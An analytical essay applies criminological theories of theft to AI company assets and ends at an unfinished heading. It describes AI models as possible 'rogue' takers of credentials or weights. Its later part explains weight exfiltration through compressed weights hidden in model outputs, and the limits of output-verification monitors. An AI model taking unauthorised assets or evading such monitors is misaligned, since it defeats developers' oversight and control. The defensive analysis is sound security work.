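# Which AI assets thieves and rogue models would find most attractive to take

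## What makes something attractive to steal?

Criminologists use the term target suitability for how well an item's properties fit what a thief wants and can manage. Burglars leave most of a house's contents behind and take cash, jewellery and a few kinds of electronics. For more than forty years, researchers have tried to work out which properties guide such choices, studying cars, razors, game consoles and wild parrots. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also own assets that outsiders, employees and perhaps AI models themselves might take. At least three of the properties in this research are directly relevant to those assets: portability, resale value and concealability. No published study appears to have assessed AI assets against the criminologists' lists of properties, so any ranking of those assets by attractiveness is an inference from research on other goods.

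### The assets

The assets in question are of five kinds. The sizes below are rough and vary a good deal from one company to the next.

| Asset | What it is | Rough size | What its holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training | Hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes for a large model | Run the model on other machines, out of the developer's sight, and retrain it |
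| Training data | The text, code, images and human-written examples from which a model learns | Tens of terabytes for a large text collection; a few gigabytes or less for a set of expert-written examples | Train another model without gathering, cleaning or paying for the material |
| Research secrets | Unpublished methods, code, results and plans | Anything from one sentence to some gigabytes of code | Copy what works and skip the experiments that failed |
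| API key | A short secret string that lets software use a paid service and bills the key's owner | Usually a few hundred characters at most | Use the service at the owner's expense until the owner cancels the key |
| Computing credits | A prepaid or promotional balance that buys time on a cloud provider's machines | No file at all, only an entry in the provider's accounts | Run software, including AI models, until the balance is gone |

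A model's weights are its learned numbers, and one trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A collection of 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes a token. Size is a poor guide to how soon a thief can use what was stolen. Weights are useless without suitable software and a set of expensive chips, whereas a key works at once from any laptop. Stealing keys or credits also involves moving almost no data. The thief takes a credential, meaning any secret that proves the right to use a system, and uses whatever it unlocks.

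### Offender, target, guardian

Most research on target choice goes back to routine activity theory, which the American criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979. In this theory, a theft happens when a likely offender and a suitable target are in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian present. Crime can therefore rise with no change in the number of people inclined to steal, if suitable targets become more common. Cohen and Felson attributed part of the steep rise in American burglary during the 1970s to the spread of lightweight electronic goods in homes. They also estimated that cars had about 220 times the theft risk of furniture and other non-electric household durables.

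They named four properties that affect how suitable a target is, whose initials spell VIVA: value, inertia, visibility and accessibility. Inertia is weight and anything else that makes the target hard to move. Visibility is whether the offender can see the target, and accessibility is whether the offender can get at it.

In *Hot Products* (1999), a review for the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), the British criminologist Ronald Clarke pointed out that Cohen and Felson had given VIVA a single paragraph and never meant it to be definitive. He argued that VIVA covered both assault victims and stolen objects, so it fitted neither closely. He also objected that it left out the thief's motive and considered only the moment of the taking, although a thief also has to think of the theft beforehand and hide or sell the goods afterwards.

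### Clarke's six properties

Clarke replaced the older list with CRAVED, which stands for concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. Hot products, the kinds of item that thieves take far more often than others, tend to have these qualities. Both lists include value. Removability is the opposite of inertia, and availability covers both visibility and accessibility. Clarke thought the older list had given too little weight to whether an item is concealable, enjoyable and disposable, probably because it took too little account of what thieves do with what they steal.

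A *concealable* thing is easy to hide during the theft and hard to recognise later. Car thieves seldom take a Rolls-Royce for their own use because one parked outside their home would look suspicious. Clarke also included things whose theft the owner never notices. A pound coin is safer to take from a full purse than from a nearly empty one, and workers can pilfer bricks and coal because nobody knows exactly how much is in the pile.

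*Removable* means easy to carry off. Clarke gives the example of Wild West robbers who held up the wagons and trains carrying silver from the Californian mines. The robberies stopped when the mine owners began casting the silver in 600-pound lumps. But how well weight protects an item depends on the thief. A shoplifter can hide a bottle or two of whisky, while a burglar who enters the same shop at night can take cartons.

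*Available* covers both whether a product exists and how easily thieves can reach it. New products such as mobile phones quickly create their own illegal market. Cars become more exposed to theft as they age, perhaps because they pass to owners in poorer districts with less off-street parking.

*Valuable* has to mean valuable to the thief. Cars about five years old are at more risk partly because their parts are worth more in total than the whole car. A joyrider cares about acceleration, whatever the price. Clarke treated two components of value as separate properties. One is whether the thing is *enjoyable*. Burglars take televisions and video recorders but leave microwave ovens and food processors that are just as available and worth as much. The other is whether it is *disposable*, by which Clarke meant easy to sell.

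Bowers and Johnson (2013), in *Understanding Theft of ‘Hot Products’*, a guide for American police, gave the rule of thumb that the more of the listed properties an item has, the more thieves will covet it. A product can still be a common target if it lacks some of them. Bicycles are hard to hide but can be ridden away, and disposable razors are neither much fun nor especially valuable.

### What thieves took in Clarke's data

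Clarke assembled the list from records of burglary, shoplifting and vehicle theft, and in nearly all of them the losses were concentrated in a few kinds of goods. For the 1998 British Crime Survey, interviewers asked nearly 15,000 adults about crimes against them in the previous year. Burglars had taken cash in 41 percent of incidents, video recorders in 35 percent and jewellery in 34 percent, but computer equipment in only 9 percent. American drugstores each stock 15,000 to 35,000 products. When eight chains listed the products they lost most often, all eight named the same 46, mostly painkillers, contraceptives and razors.

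The best theft figures are for vehicles, because insurers know how many of each model are on the road and can calculate a rate. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which the American insurance industry supports, compares models by the theft claims their owners make in the first three years. With the average for 1993–95 set at 100, the worst model scored 665, about twenty times as high as the best, which scored 33. Clarke attributed little of this variation to differences in security, though extra protection on the worst models cut their theft rates considerably.

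The same records show how much attractiveness depends on who is stealing. Clarke and Patricia Harris sorted thefts of 121 models sold in the United States in 1983–85 by purpose: stripping for parts, temporary use such as joyriding, and permanent retention, where the owner never got the car back. None of the twelve models most at risk of temporary use was in the top twelve for either other purpose, though four models were in the top twelve for both stripping and permanent retention. A large Mercedes saloon ranked first for permanent retention and hundredth for temporary use, while the Buick Riviera ranked first for temporary use and 66th for permanent retention. Thieves stripped parts from the Volkswagen Cabriolet, which had a good German radio, at a rate of 141 per 1,000 cars a year, against an average of 13. A single ranking of "most stolen cars" would have mixed up three different crimes,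 and a single ranking of AI assets would likewise mix up what a fraudster, a rival company and a foreign government want to steal.

Clarke acknowledged a second problem with such data, which is that owners protect what they expect to lose. Many American supermarkets keep cigarettes in a separate booth, and householders put their best jewellery in the bank, so theft records measure, in Clarke's words, "what thieves desire and what they are able to steal". An AI company that guards its weights closely but is careless with its keys will record many stolen keys and few stolen weights, regardless of which thieves would prefer.

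### How well the list predicts theft

Later researchers have tried to check CRAVED against data that Clarke did not have. Wellsmith and Burrell (2005), in *Influences of Purchase Price and Ownership Levels on Theft Targets*, used every domestic burglary that police recorded in Sandwell, a borough in the English West Midlands, between June 1997 and September 2003. They sorted the stolen property into 31 categories and compared theft trends with prices and with the share of households that owned each item. The most frequently stolen goods fitted the CRAVED description, but this is weak evidence because many small, enjoyable valuables fit it. Stronger evidence is that theft of a product rose and fell roughly as it passed from novelty to mass market to saturation, with some exceptions. Bowers and Johnson describe burglars in one British county switching from video recorders to DVD players over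 the same years, as video recorders fell in price and nearly everyone came to own one.

Quinn, Clare and colleagues (2022) used a more rigorous design in *Explaining offenders’ longitudinal product-specific target selection*. For each month from 2012 to 2019, they counted the burglaries in Western Australia in which thieves took each of eight models of game console. Consoles are similar in size and weight, so concealability and removability stay roughly constant and the effect of the other properties is easier to see. The researchers estimated value from second-hand prices in archived British online advertisements, availability from cumulative world sales minus an allowance for broken machines, and disposability from how often people in Western Australia searched for the console on Google.

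Thefts of a console rose and fell with how disposable (easy to sell) it was over its life, even after accounting for changes in price and in the number of consoles. In comparisons between consoles that ignored change over time, both disposability and value were linked to theft. The search measure is the weak point because it captures how much people want a console, which only indirectly indicates how easily a burglar could sell one.

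The longest argument over the list is about parrot poaching. Criminologists can treat each parrot species as a product, because species differ in looks, price and ease of capture, and trappers take some far more than others. Stephen Pires and Clarke did this for the 22 parrot species of Mexico, splitting availability into abundance and accessibility. They correlated each property separately with the estimated number of birds poachers caught each year. Poachers caught the most birds from common species living near people, and Pires and Clarke concluded that poaching was mostly opportunistic, with trappers taking what was easy to get.

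Tella and Hiraldo (2014), in *Illegal and Legal Parrot Trade Shows a Long-Term, Cross-Cultural Preference*, went back to the Mexican data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 13,375 birds that wildlife agents had seized between 1995 and 2005, and a statistical model that weighs several properties at once. Their measure of attractiveness combined size, colour and the ability to imitate speech. Amazons and macaws scored highest, and their prices averaged six times those of other parrots. After adjusting for how many years Mexico had permitted the trapping of each species, they found that these birds appeared among the seizures more often than their legal availability would predict. The disagreement is partly due to method, because a simple correlation can hide a preference if the birds people most want are also scarce.

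Working with ecologists, Pires then tested the whole list on Indonesia's 89 parrot species, using statistical controls that the earlier work had lacked. *What drives the illegal parrot trade?* (Pires, Olah and colleagues, 2021) combined market surveys and police seizures from 1997 to 2018, in which 31 of the species appeared. The study tested which properties separated those 31 from the rest, correcting for similarities between related species. Disposability was a significant predictor in every period examined. Attractiveness was significant in the earlier and later periods separately, but fell just short of significance when the two were pooled. Accessibility ranked highest in a machine-learning model of the same data, but was not significant in the corrected regressions. Abundance, value, removability and concealability did not predict trade.

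Together, the seven properties explained only about a fifth of the variation, which Pires and colleagues describe as normal for criminology. Some of the measures are also rough. The researchers lacked market prices for 83 of the 89 species and used conservation status as a proxy for value, so the null result for value means little. They measured disposability by the number of birds that Indonesia exported legally, but they suspect that traders pass off many wild-caught birds as captive-bred to export them. If so, the export figures include some of the illegal trade they are supposed to predict.

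Together, these tests give good support to disposability and fair support to availability. The evidence on value depends on how the researchers measured it and what they held constant. Removability and concealability get little support, but hardly any of these studies could have detected their effects. Consoles are all about the same size, and trappers in Indonesia catch many species the same way, with glue on the trees where the birds roost. AI assets vary far more in size, with two terabytes of weights roughly ten billion times as large as an API key, so a property that barely matters among parrots may matter a great deal among AI assets.

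None of this work explains much about why people offend. In Mongabay's *CSI but for parrots* (2021), Tanya Wyatt, a criminologist not involved in the Indonesian study, called the model useful but said it does not address the motivations behind wildlife crime. The model describes the target and assumes the thief's purpose, so anyone applying it has to specify that purpose.

### Why resale matters so much

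Clarke suspected that how often a product is stolen may depend critically on its disposability alone, meaning how easily a thief can sell it. For someone who steals for a living, stolen goods are worth nothing until a buyer pays. Until then the thief has to store them, and they can be recognised and tie the thief to the crime. Burglars mostly want cash, often for drugs, and in the interview studies that Quinn and colleagues review, offenders named ease of disposal and second-hand price as their most important reasons for picking particular goods. In a virtual-reality house, experienced burglars took lighter and more valuable hauls than people with no criminal history, and even distinguished between iPad models.

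Ease of resale can matter more to thieves than price, as lorry thefts show. Among heavy goods vehicles in England and Wales in 1994, livestock carriers had the highest theft rate, 56 for every 1,000 registered, and the lowest average value, about £6,300. Refuse trucks, which have little private second-hand market, averaged more than £27,000, and thieves took about one in 1,000. Clarke thought that many of the livestock carriers were horse boxes, which private owners like to buy second-hand, and that an ordinary trade in used vehicles gives thieves both customers and cover. Another possibility is demand for parts, since three-quarters of the stolen horse boxes were of one make.

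Buyers also influence which goods thieves take and how much they steal. Thieves rarely took Ferraris, which are easy to identify and have a tiny illegal market. In Texas and other states near Mexico, police recovered a smaller share of stolen cars when the model was widely available in Mexico, apparently because smugglers picked models that would blend in there and that local mechanics could service. One dealer in stolen car stereos had 300 to 400 regular customers. When police in one American operation posed as buyers of stolen cars to catch the thieves, car theft in the surrounding area went up because thieves had a new place to sell.

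Resale value also falls over time. A thief told one of the researchers Clarke cites that a stolen video recorder had once sold for seventy or eighty pounds, but seven years later sold for fifteen or twenty, because by then a new one cost no more than a stolen one used to. AI assets also have a shelf life, which ends when the owner revokes them, someone spends them or newer products overtake them.

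All of this applies to thieves who sell what they steal. Joyriders, who accounted for most car theft in the countries Clarke examined, don't need a buyer, so the lack of a market for a car doesn't deter them. A government that wanted a rival country's model weights to run the model itself wouldn't need a buyer either, but it would need the chips and the engineers.

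## Does research on stolen goods apply to things that can be copied?

The studies of cars, consoles and parrots all concern things that the owner no longer has after a theft. If a government copied a rival's model weights, the developer would still have the originals and might never find out. Criminologists have argued since the early 2000s about how much of their theory applies to things that can be copied. Most of what they know about targets does seem to apply, but several of the properties that make a target attractive need new definitions, and copying adds some that burglars never had to consider.

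### The dispute

The criminologist Majid Yar set out the main objection in 2005. Routine activity theory depends on an offender and a target being in the same place at the same time, but there is arguably no distance between any two points on the internet. Koops (2010), in *The internet and its opportunities for cybercrime*, quotes Yar's conclusion that the theory is "of limited utility" in such an environment. Yar also examined the four VIVA properties. Value applies online much as it does offline, but the other three change meaning. Data weigh nothing, so inertia has to mean something like file size and the capacity of the thief's computer. Visibility and access change because an offender on another continent can look for vulnerable machines as easily as a neighbour can.

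Ife, Davies and colleagues reviewed the same debate in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) and were more optimistic. They think value, visibility and access translate to the digital world "quite seamlessly". A target is visible if it has an online presence or a well-known software flaw, and accessible if there are many ways into the system that holds it. They accept Yar's point that file size can act as inertia, but *Comparing Victims of Phishing and Malware Attacks* (2015) argues that inertia seldom matters in information theft, except perhaps with extremely large databases. That exception matters here because model weights and training collections are extremely large.

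Both sides redefine the terms but disagree about whether the result is still the same theory. That disagreement matters a good deal for explaining where and when cybercrime happens, but less for comparing targets, which requires only knowing the targets' properties.

In *Superhighway Robbery* (2003), Graeme Newman and Ronald Clarke examined crime in online commerce and listed the kinds of information that offenders target: intellectual property, intelligence, information systems, and services such as banking. An AI company's assets fit these headings fairly well. Weights and training data are intellectual property, research secrets are a kind of intelligence, and keys and credits give access to services. Newman and Clarke also argued that information is itself a hot product, and used the CRAVED list to show this. The weakness of this argument is that "information" is a very broad category.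 It includes both an API key and a 60-terabyte text collection, which differ in size, in who would buy them and in how long they stay useful.

### Tests on victims of cybercrime

Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) later tested the theory in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, using a Dutch survey of 9,161 people to see whether value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship were related to victimisation in six kinds of cybercrime. Visibility was clearly related to it. The results for accessibility and people's own precautions varied from crime to crime. Value and technical protection had almost no effect.

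Other tests of the theory have had similarly mixed results. Jansen and Leukfeldt interviewed 30 victims for *Phishing and Malware Attacks on Online Banking Customers in the Netherlands* and found that target suitability had only a marginal influence. About a third of the victims already knew about the scam they fell for. *Towards the normalization of cybercrime victimization*, an analysis of survey data from 17,811 Europeans, generally supported the theory for shopping fraud, banking fraud and cyber-attacks, although few economic characteristics were related to victimisation.

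These studies compare people, whereas the question about AI assets is which possession a thief would choose. A fraudster who sends the same email to a million addresses does not choose recipients by wealth, so it is unsurprising that value predicts little. Someone who breaks into an AI company has already chosen the victim and can then choose what to take. Some evidence suggests that cybercriminals weigh value when they have a choice. Ife and colleagues cite research in which people using stolen email accounts searched them for words such as "bank" and "money" to judge what the accounts were worth. The finding on visibility probably applies better to AI assets, because anyone who looks can find an exposed password or key, whoever owns it.

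The closest study to the subject of AI assets is Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*. They applied several criminological theories to 18 incidents in which AI agents departed from rules or instructions, and observed in passing that a leaked credential has "value, no inertia, visibility, and access". That description makes it about as suitable as a target can be, but they did not compare credentials with weights, data or other company assets. Their cases also come from what developers, government evaluators and independent investigators chose to publish, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents take one thing and leave another. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also treats the model as the offender, but the target hardly matters in its experiment, which tests a different part of routine activity theory, namely whether AI models take fewer shortcuts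 when they are told in a note that a human auditor reviews every file change.

### The properties restated

The definitions below adapt the older lists to AI assets. They follow from the theory, but nobody has tested them on thefts from AI companies.

For files, inertia becomes portability, which depends mainly on the file's size and how much outgoing bandwidth a thief can use without being noticed. Two terabytes of weights take about four and a half hours to transfer at a billion bits a second. If the thief has to keep to a million bits a second to blend in with ordinary traffic, the transfer takes about six months. An API key would take a few milliseconds at most, even at the slower speed. As with Clarke's shoplifter and burglar, portability also depends on the thief, since an employee who can plug in a drive does not need the network.

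Availability differs from one AI asset to the next. Leading developers are widely known to have model weights, but few people know where the weights are or can reach them. Outsiders may not even know that a particular research secret exists. Anyone who searches public code can find and copy a key that a programmer left there by mistake.

Concealability covers three things a thief may have to hide: taking the asset, holding it and using it. Stolen weights are easy to hold because they fit on a small drive, and a thief can run them on private machines that the developer can't monitor, but it is hard to get so much data out unseen. Copying a key may leave no trace, but every request the thief makes with it passes through the provider's systems and appears on the owner's account. Research secrets may be the easiest to use unnoticed, because a company that copies a method can say that its own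 staff thought of it.

For these assets, disposability depends on finding a buyer who can check the goods. A buyer can inspect a stolen car before paying, but has to see a secret training method to judge it, and after that has little reason to pay. Keys avoid this problem because one cheap request shows whether a key works. A seller of weights could let a buyer query the model before handing over the file, but the buyer would still have to trust that the file contained the same model.

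Large markets exist where buyers can easily check the goods. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, describes forums where criminals sell card details in batches called dumps for an average of $100. Each dump is drawn from tens to hundreds of accounts. There is no comparable evidence of an open market in stolen frontier model weights.

Value still means value to the thief. Enjoyment probably matters less for AI assets, though not for every thief. Koops lists curiosity and fame among hackers' motives, and either could lead someone to take weights with no plan to sell or use them.

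### What copying adds

Digital assets also have three properties that stolen goods rarely have.

First, the owner keeps the original. A developer whose weights leak can still sell access to the model, but it has lost exclusive control. Copying also makes recovery close to impossible. Police can return a stolen car to its owner, but they can't recover a stolen file in the same way because nobody can prove that the thief has deleted every copy.

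The second is that a thief can sell the same thing many times. Koops points out that digital copies lose no quality, so the hundredth buyer gets exactly what the first one got. A single theft could therefore be very profitable, but each buyer can also become a competing seller, which pushes down prices. The National Institute of Justice found that the more stolen card data was available from a country, the less it cost. A thief with a valuable file might do better to sell it once, for a high price, to someone who will keep it secret. A government or company that wants an advantage over rivals also has reason not to pass its copy on.

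The third property is that someone other than the thief can end the asset's useful life. A stolen video recorder loses its value over years, but the owner of an API key can revoke it in seconds, making every copy worthless. Designers of physical goods have tried to get the same effect. Ife and colleagues describe a car number plate that breaks when a thief removes it, and apps that lock a stolen phone remotely.

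Model weights have no such switch, so the developer cannot turn them off once they are on the thief's machines. They become obsolete only when something better is available at a price the thief can pay, and even then only for some purposes. A company trying to sell the best model on the market has little use for last year's weights, but they may still be good enough for someone who wants a model without safeguards. Training data may stay useful longer, because a well-made set of expert answers can help train several generations of models. A research secret stays secret only until the developer publishes it or a competitor works it out independently.

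### Assets that are copied and assets that are used up

These differences divide the five assets into two groups. Weights, training data and research secrets can be copied, so the owner still has them after a theft. Stolen API access and computing credits cost the owner money, because each request made with a stolen key adds to the owner's bill and each hour of stolen machine time uses up the owner's credits.

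An API key falls partly into both groups. A thief can copy the key and sell it to fifty people, but they all draw on one account. The more buyers there are, the sooner they reach its spending limit or alert the owner.

When someone uses up an asset, the owner finds out from an unexpected bill or an empty balance. When someone copies one, nothing is missing, so the owner has to spot the transfer while it is happening, find traces of it in the logs, or recognise the asset when it turns up elsewhere. Small losses can still go unnoticed when an asset is used up. Koops describes a digital version of Clarke's pound coin, in which an offender takes half a cent from each of ten thousand bank accounts. Similarly, a company that spends millions on computing could overlook a thief who uses a few hundred dollars' worth.

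Reported thefts will overrepresent assets that are used up, because their owners are more likely to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nobody may have managed it, nobody may have noticed, or a victim may have kept quiet. Koops notes that businesses are often reluctant to report cybercrime because they fear for their reputations. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence that weights are hard to steal, but poor evidence that thieves do not want them.

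### Five takers

Joyriders and parts thieves want different cars, and the people who might steal from an AI company differ even more in what they can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes closed models as attractive to actors "ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states". Most potential takers fall into five types.

| Taker | Who or what it is | Likely purpose | Needs a buyer? |
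|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal reseller | A person or group that steals for money | To sell the asset, or sell access to it | Yes |
| Rival developer | Another organisation that builds AI models | To build a better model, or build one more cheaply | No |
| State service | An intelligence agency, or a group working for one | To use the model, or learn what another country can do | No |
| Insider | An employee, contractor or other person with authorised access | Money, a new job, a cause or a grievance | Sometimes |
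| Rogue model | An AI model that takes or uses things nobody authorised it to take or use | To complete a task or pursue some other goal | No |

The same asset can be worth a great deal to one thief and almost nothing to another. A state service with its own data centres could run stolen weights for years, but a small-time reseller couldn't run them and would have to find a customer with the right machines. The reseller could sell a working key for money the same day.

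Insiders differ from other human thieves mainly in their access. Someone who copies files on the way to a new job may be acting for a rival, and someone under pressure from a foreign agency may be acting for a state. The asset's value then depends on who receives it, and how easily it can be moved and hidden depends on what the insider can reach and carry.

A rogue model may also start inside the developer's systems. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that routine activity theory takes the supply of likely offenders as given, so researchers can apply it to software without attributing a mind or human motives to it. The meaning of value does change, because an asset is valuable to a model only so far as it helps with whatever the model is doing. A model has no use for a buyer unless its goal requires money.

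## How hard are model weights to carry off, and who could use them?

The main obstacle to stealing model weights over a network is their size. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief who can send out one megabyte a second without attracting attention needs about 11.6 days to move it. If the thief first compresses the file to a tenth of its size, the transfer takes about 28 hours.

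One byte per parameter is a fair starting estimate for the size of a model's weights, because companies often run their models at lower precision than they train them. At that size, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which an insider could copy in about 17 minutes to a portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second.

### How far weights can shrink

Engineers usually need a compressed model to run fast, which limits how small they can make it. A thief only needs to get the file out and can repair the damage from compression afterwards with some extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further this lets a thief compress a model.

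In one research scenario, a skilled and patient group has already broken into a server running the model and can read the unencrypted weights. Nobody in the group can plug in a drive, so the weights have to leave over the network. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the attackers use steganography, hiding pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers that the model sends to accounts they control.

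The most convincing result comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers cut it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the amount in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. They call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer fourteen. At 0.58 bits per parameter, the score dropped to 48.4 percent. A model with random weights scored 25.6 percent after the same retraining, about what guessing would achieve, so the ability must have come from the compressed weights.

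A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. Compressing it roughly tenfold, to about 1.5 bits per parameter, lowered its score from 70.5 to 48.5 percent. But the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as many tokens, so the comparison is not a fair test of size. They based their suggestion that thieves might manage a hundredfold or more on Llama-3-70B, whose compressed weights still matched the originals well at 160-fold compression. They didn't run full tests of how well that compressed model worked.

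Compressing the weights tenfold from one byte per parameter leaves 0.8 bits per parameter, between the two settings at which the small model scored 54.9 and 48.4 percent. Transferring a somewhat damaged copy in about 28 hours is therefore plausible. But nobody has published such a result for a trillion-parameter model, and the models Brown and colleagues tested on real tasks were more than a hundred times smaller.

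They also estimated how long a theft would take from a service roughly the size of GPT-4, assuming 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each. In their model, the time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the weights in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives in a day, N is the number of accounts the attackers control and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They allowed for at most 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of at most a tenth, and set c at 1/32. With both limits at their maximum, the formula gives the following times.

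| What each user receives in a day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| The text and one image | About 4 months | Under 4 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | About 6 days | Between 4 and 5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | Under 4 hours | About 7 minutes |

The researchers' headline claim, that compression cuts the time from months to days, matches the row for text and one image. Theft from a service that sends only text would still take half a year. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft about fiftyfold, more than compression does. Developers whose models produce video therefore have a harder problem than those who sell only text, unless they keep the weights on separate machines from the ones that produce the video.

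The chance of success is (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance that the defender notices on any given day and T is the number of days the theft takes. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 percent, which gives the text-only theft about a 0.2 percent chance of success without compression and about an 83 percent chance with it. If p were 1 percent, the compressed theft would succeed only about 15 percent of the time. The 0.1 percent figure is a guess, and they acknowledge that p should rise as the attackers send more. They also left out the computing needed to compress the weights on the hijacked machines, which the defender might notice too.

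The same researchers tried three defences. One was to train a model so that its weights resist compression, but this made them only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another rearranges the weights at intervals without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers could easily undo this for a single layer, but found it much harder to restore a whole model.

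They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. Adding one to a single layer took a tenth of a second. The signature was still fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Restoring their compressed model took about 800 times as much training, which would be a much harder test for the signature. Watermarks also don't prevent theft, though they can help the owner prove it later.

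### Capping and checking what leaves

Defenders can also slow the transfer by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. If it sends out only ten gigabytes, nobody can steal more than that through its network connection. But paying customers need their answers, which also use that connection. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, looked for ways to serve those customers with less traffic.

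Text compresses well when the sender and receiver have the same language model, because the sender only has to transmit what the model would not have predicted. On real chatbot conversations, a model adapted to the topic shrank the text to about 9 percent of its original size, compared with 18 percent without the adaptation. A developer who compressed text this way could set the cap on outgoing data about ten times lower, which would roughly cancel out a thief's tenfold compression of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues point out that weights are generally harder to compress than text, though they acknowledge that other researchers are working on smaller forms of weights.

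They also tested a much tighter limit, in which a strong model sends only ten yes-or-no answers and a weaker model writes the reply. Counting only questions that a stronger model had got right, the weaker model corrected 23 to 72 percent of its wrong answers on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. But much of the gain on the easier tests also appeared when the weaker model answered its own yes-or-no questions. The strong model also had access to the correct solutions while it answered, which it would not have with real customers. A company that protected its best model this way would be selling a considerably worse product.

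A thief can still hide data in the traffic that a cap permits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the model's answers for such data. (Exfiltration means moving data out of its owner's system without permission.) A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. If the developer records the seed and runs the same request again, the model should produce almost exactly the same answer. An intruder who has altered the original answer to carry hidden data will have changed some of its tokens.

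In this scheme, a separate server reruns a random sample of requests and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have chosen. The match is never perfect because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the researchers' experiments, these differences allowed more than one choice for only about 2 percent of tokens. An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed can hide data only in that variation.

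On Qwen3-30B, the largest of the four models Rinberg and colleagues tested, the check cut the information that could leak unnoticed to less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic could otherwise carry. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5 percent figure is an upper limit, and real attackers would probably manage less. But the researchers assumed the weights could not be compressed. A thief who could shrink them tenfold would need only about 20 days.

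The guarantee also assumes that the intruder cannot touch the checking server, alter the logs or predict which answers the developer will check, though the intruder may control the server that runs the model and every message it sends. It further assumes that the intruder has no other way to send data out, such as varying the timing of messages, and that nobody steals the hardware. The researchers tested only text, on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, and did not test speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up large models. They also warn that an intruder might find prompts that leave more room for hidden data than ordinary conversations do.

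It is also unclear how many false alarms the check would raise. The abstract puts the rate below one in a hundred, while the introduction gives one in ten thousand. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the scoring method suggests, nearly every 500-token answer would contain a false alarm at one in a hundred, but only about one answer in twenty would at one in ten thousand. Security staff would have to look for patterns across many answers at either rate, but they would have far more false alarms to sort through at the higher one.

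Even a perfect check would only detect hidden data, and someone would still have to act on the alarm. An attacker who has broken into thousands of servers might send a small part of the weights from each one and finish before anyone responds. Rinberg and colleagues therefore say a thief must choose between a fast theft that the defender will probably notice and a slow one that may not finish before the model loses its value.

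### Who could run a stolen copy

The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run them. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes. A server usually has eight of them, with about 1.1 terabytes in total, so a one-terabyte model fits with little room left for users' conversations. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A thief could rent one by the hour for far less, but the cloud company would have payment records and could help investigators. A well-funded criminal group could probably run a stolen model for a small number of users, but serving millions would take a data centre.

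Compression makes a model quicker to steal but harder to use, because it damages the model and someone has to retrain the copy. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, since the machine has to hold corrections and running averages as well as the weights. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 16 terabytes, which is more than the memory of a hundred H200 chips. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need less memory, but they might also repair less of the damage. Thieves who can't send much data unnoticed need compression most, so they also need a large set of chips to retrain the copy.

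A thief also needs code that matches the weights in order to run them. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, normally publish the code or enough detail for others to write it. Developers of closed models keep the model's structure secret, so someone with only the weights would have to work out how the parts fit together. An intruder who reached the weights would probably look for the code as well, which is tiny by comparison. The code might even be the better thing to take first, because a rival could learn from it without running the model.

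State services and rival developers are best placed to meet these requirements, because they may already have the chips and the engineers. A rival would still have trouble using the model openly, because its staff would know where the model came from and customers might recognise it. A state service that wanted the model for its own analysts or hackers would not have these problems. A rival can also train its own model on the other model's answers, which is cheaper and less risky than stealing the weights.

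### Who would buy one

Stolen weights have few possible buyers, because a buyer needs the chips and skills to run them. Most of these buyers would also be dangerous for an ordinary criminal to approach. An intelligence service might prefer to steal the weights rather than buy them, and a company could report the seller to the police. Any sales would therefore probably be private, and private deals seldom come to light, so the absence of public listings is weak evidence about what states would pay.

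A thief who couldn't sell the file might run the model and charge for access. This avoids handing over the weights but requires expensive machines, and the thief would have to compete with legitimate services. Criminals already sell access more cheaply by using accounts that someone else pays for, which requires neither stolen weights nor chips of their own. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's security researchers found such groups running up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.

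The developer itself may also pay a thief a ransom not to publish the weights. The thief would not need to find a buyer who can verify them, because the developer can recognise its own model from a small sample. The developer would have to trust the thief to delete every copy, but it might still pay if publication would destroy the advantage of a model that cost a very large sum to train.

### How an owner might recognise its model

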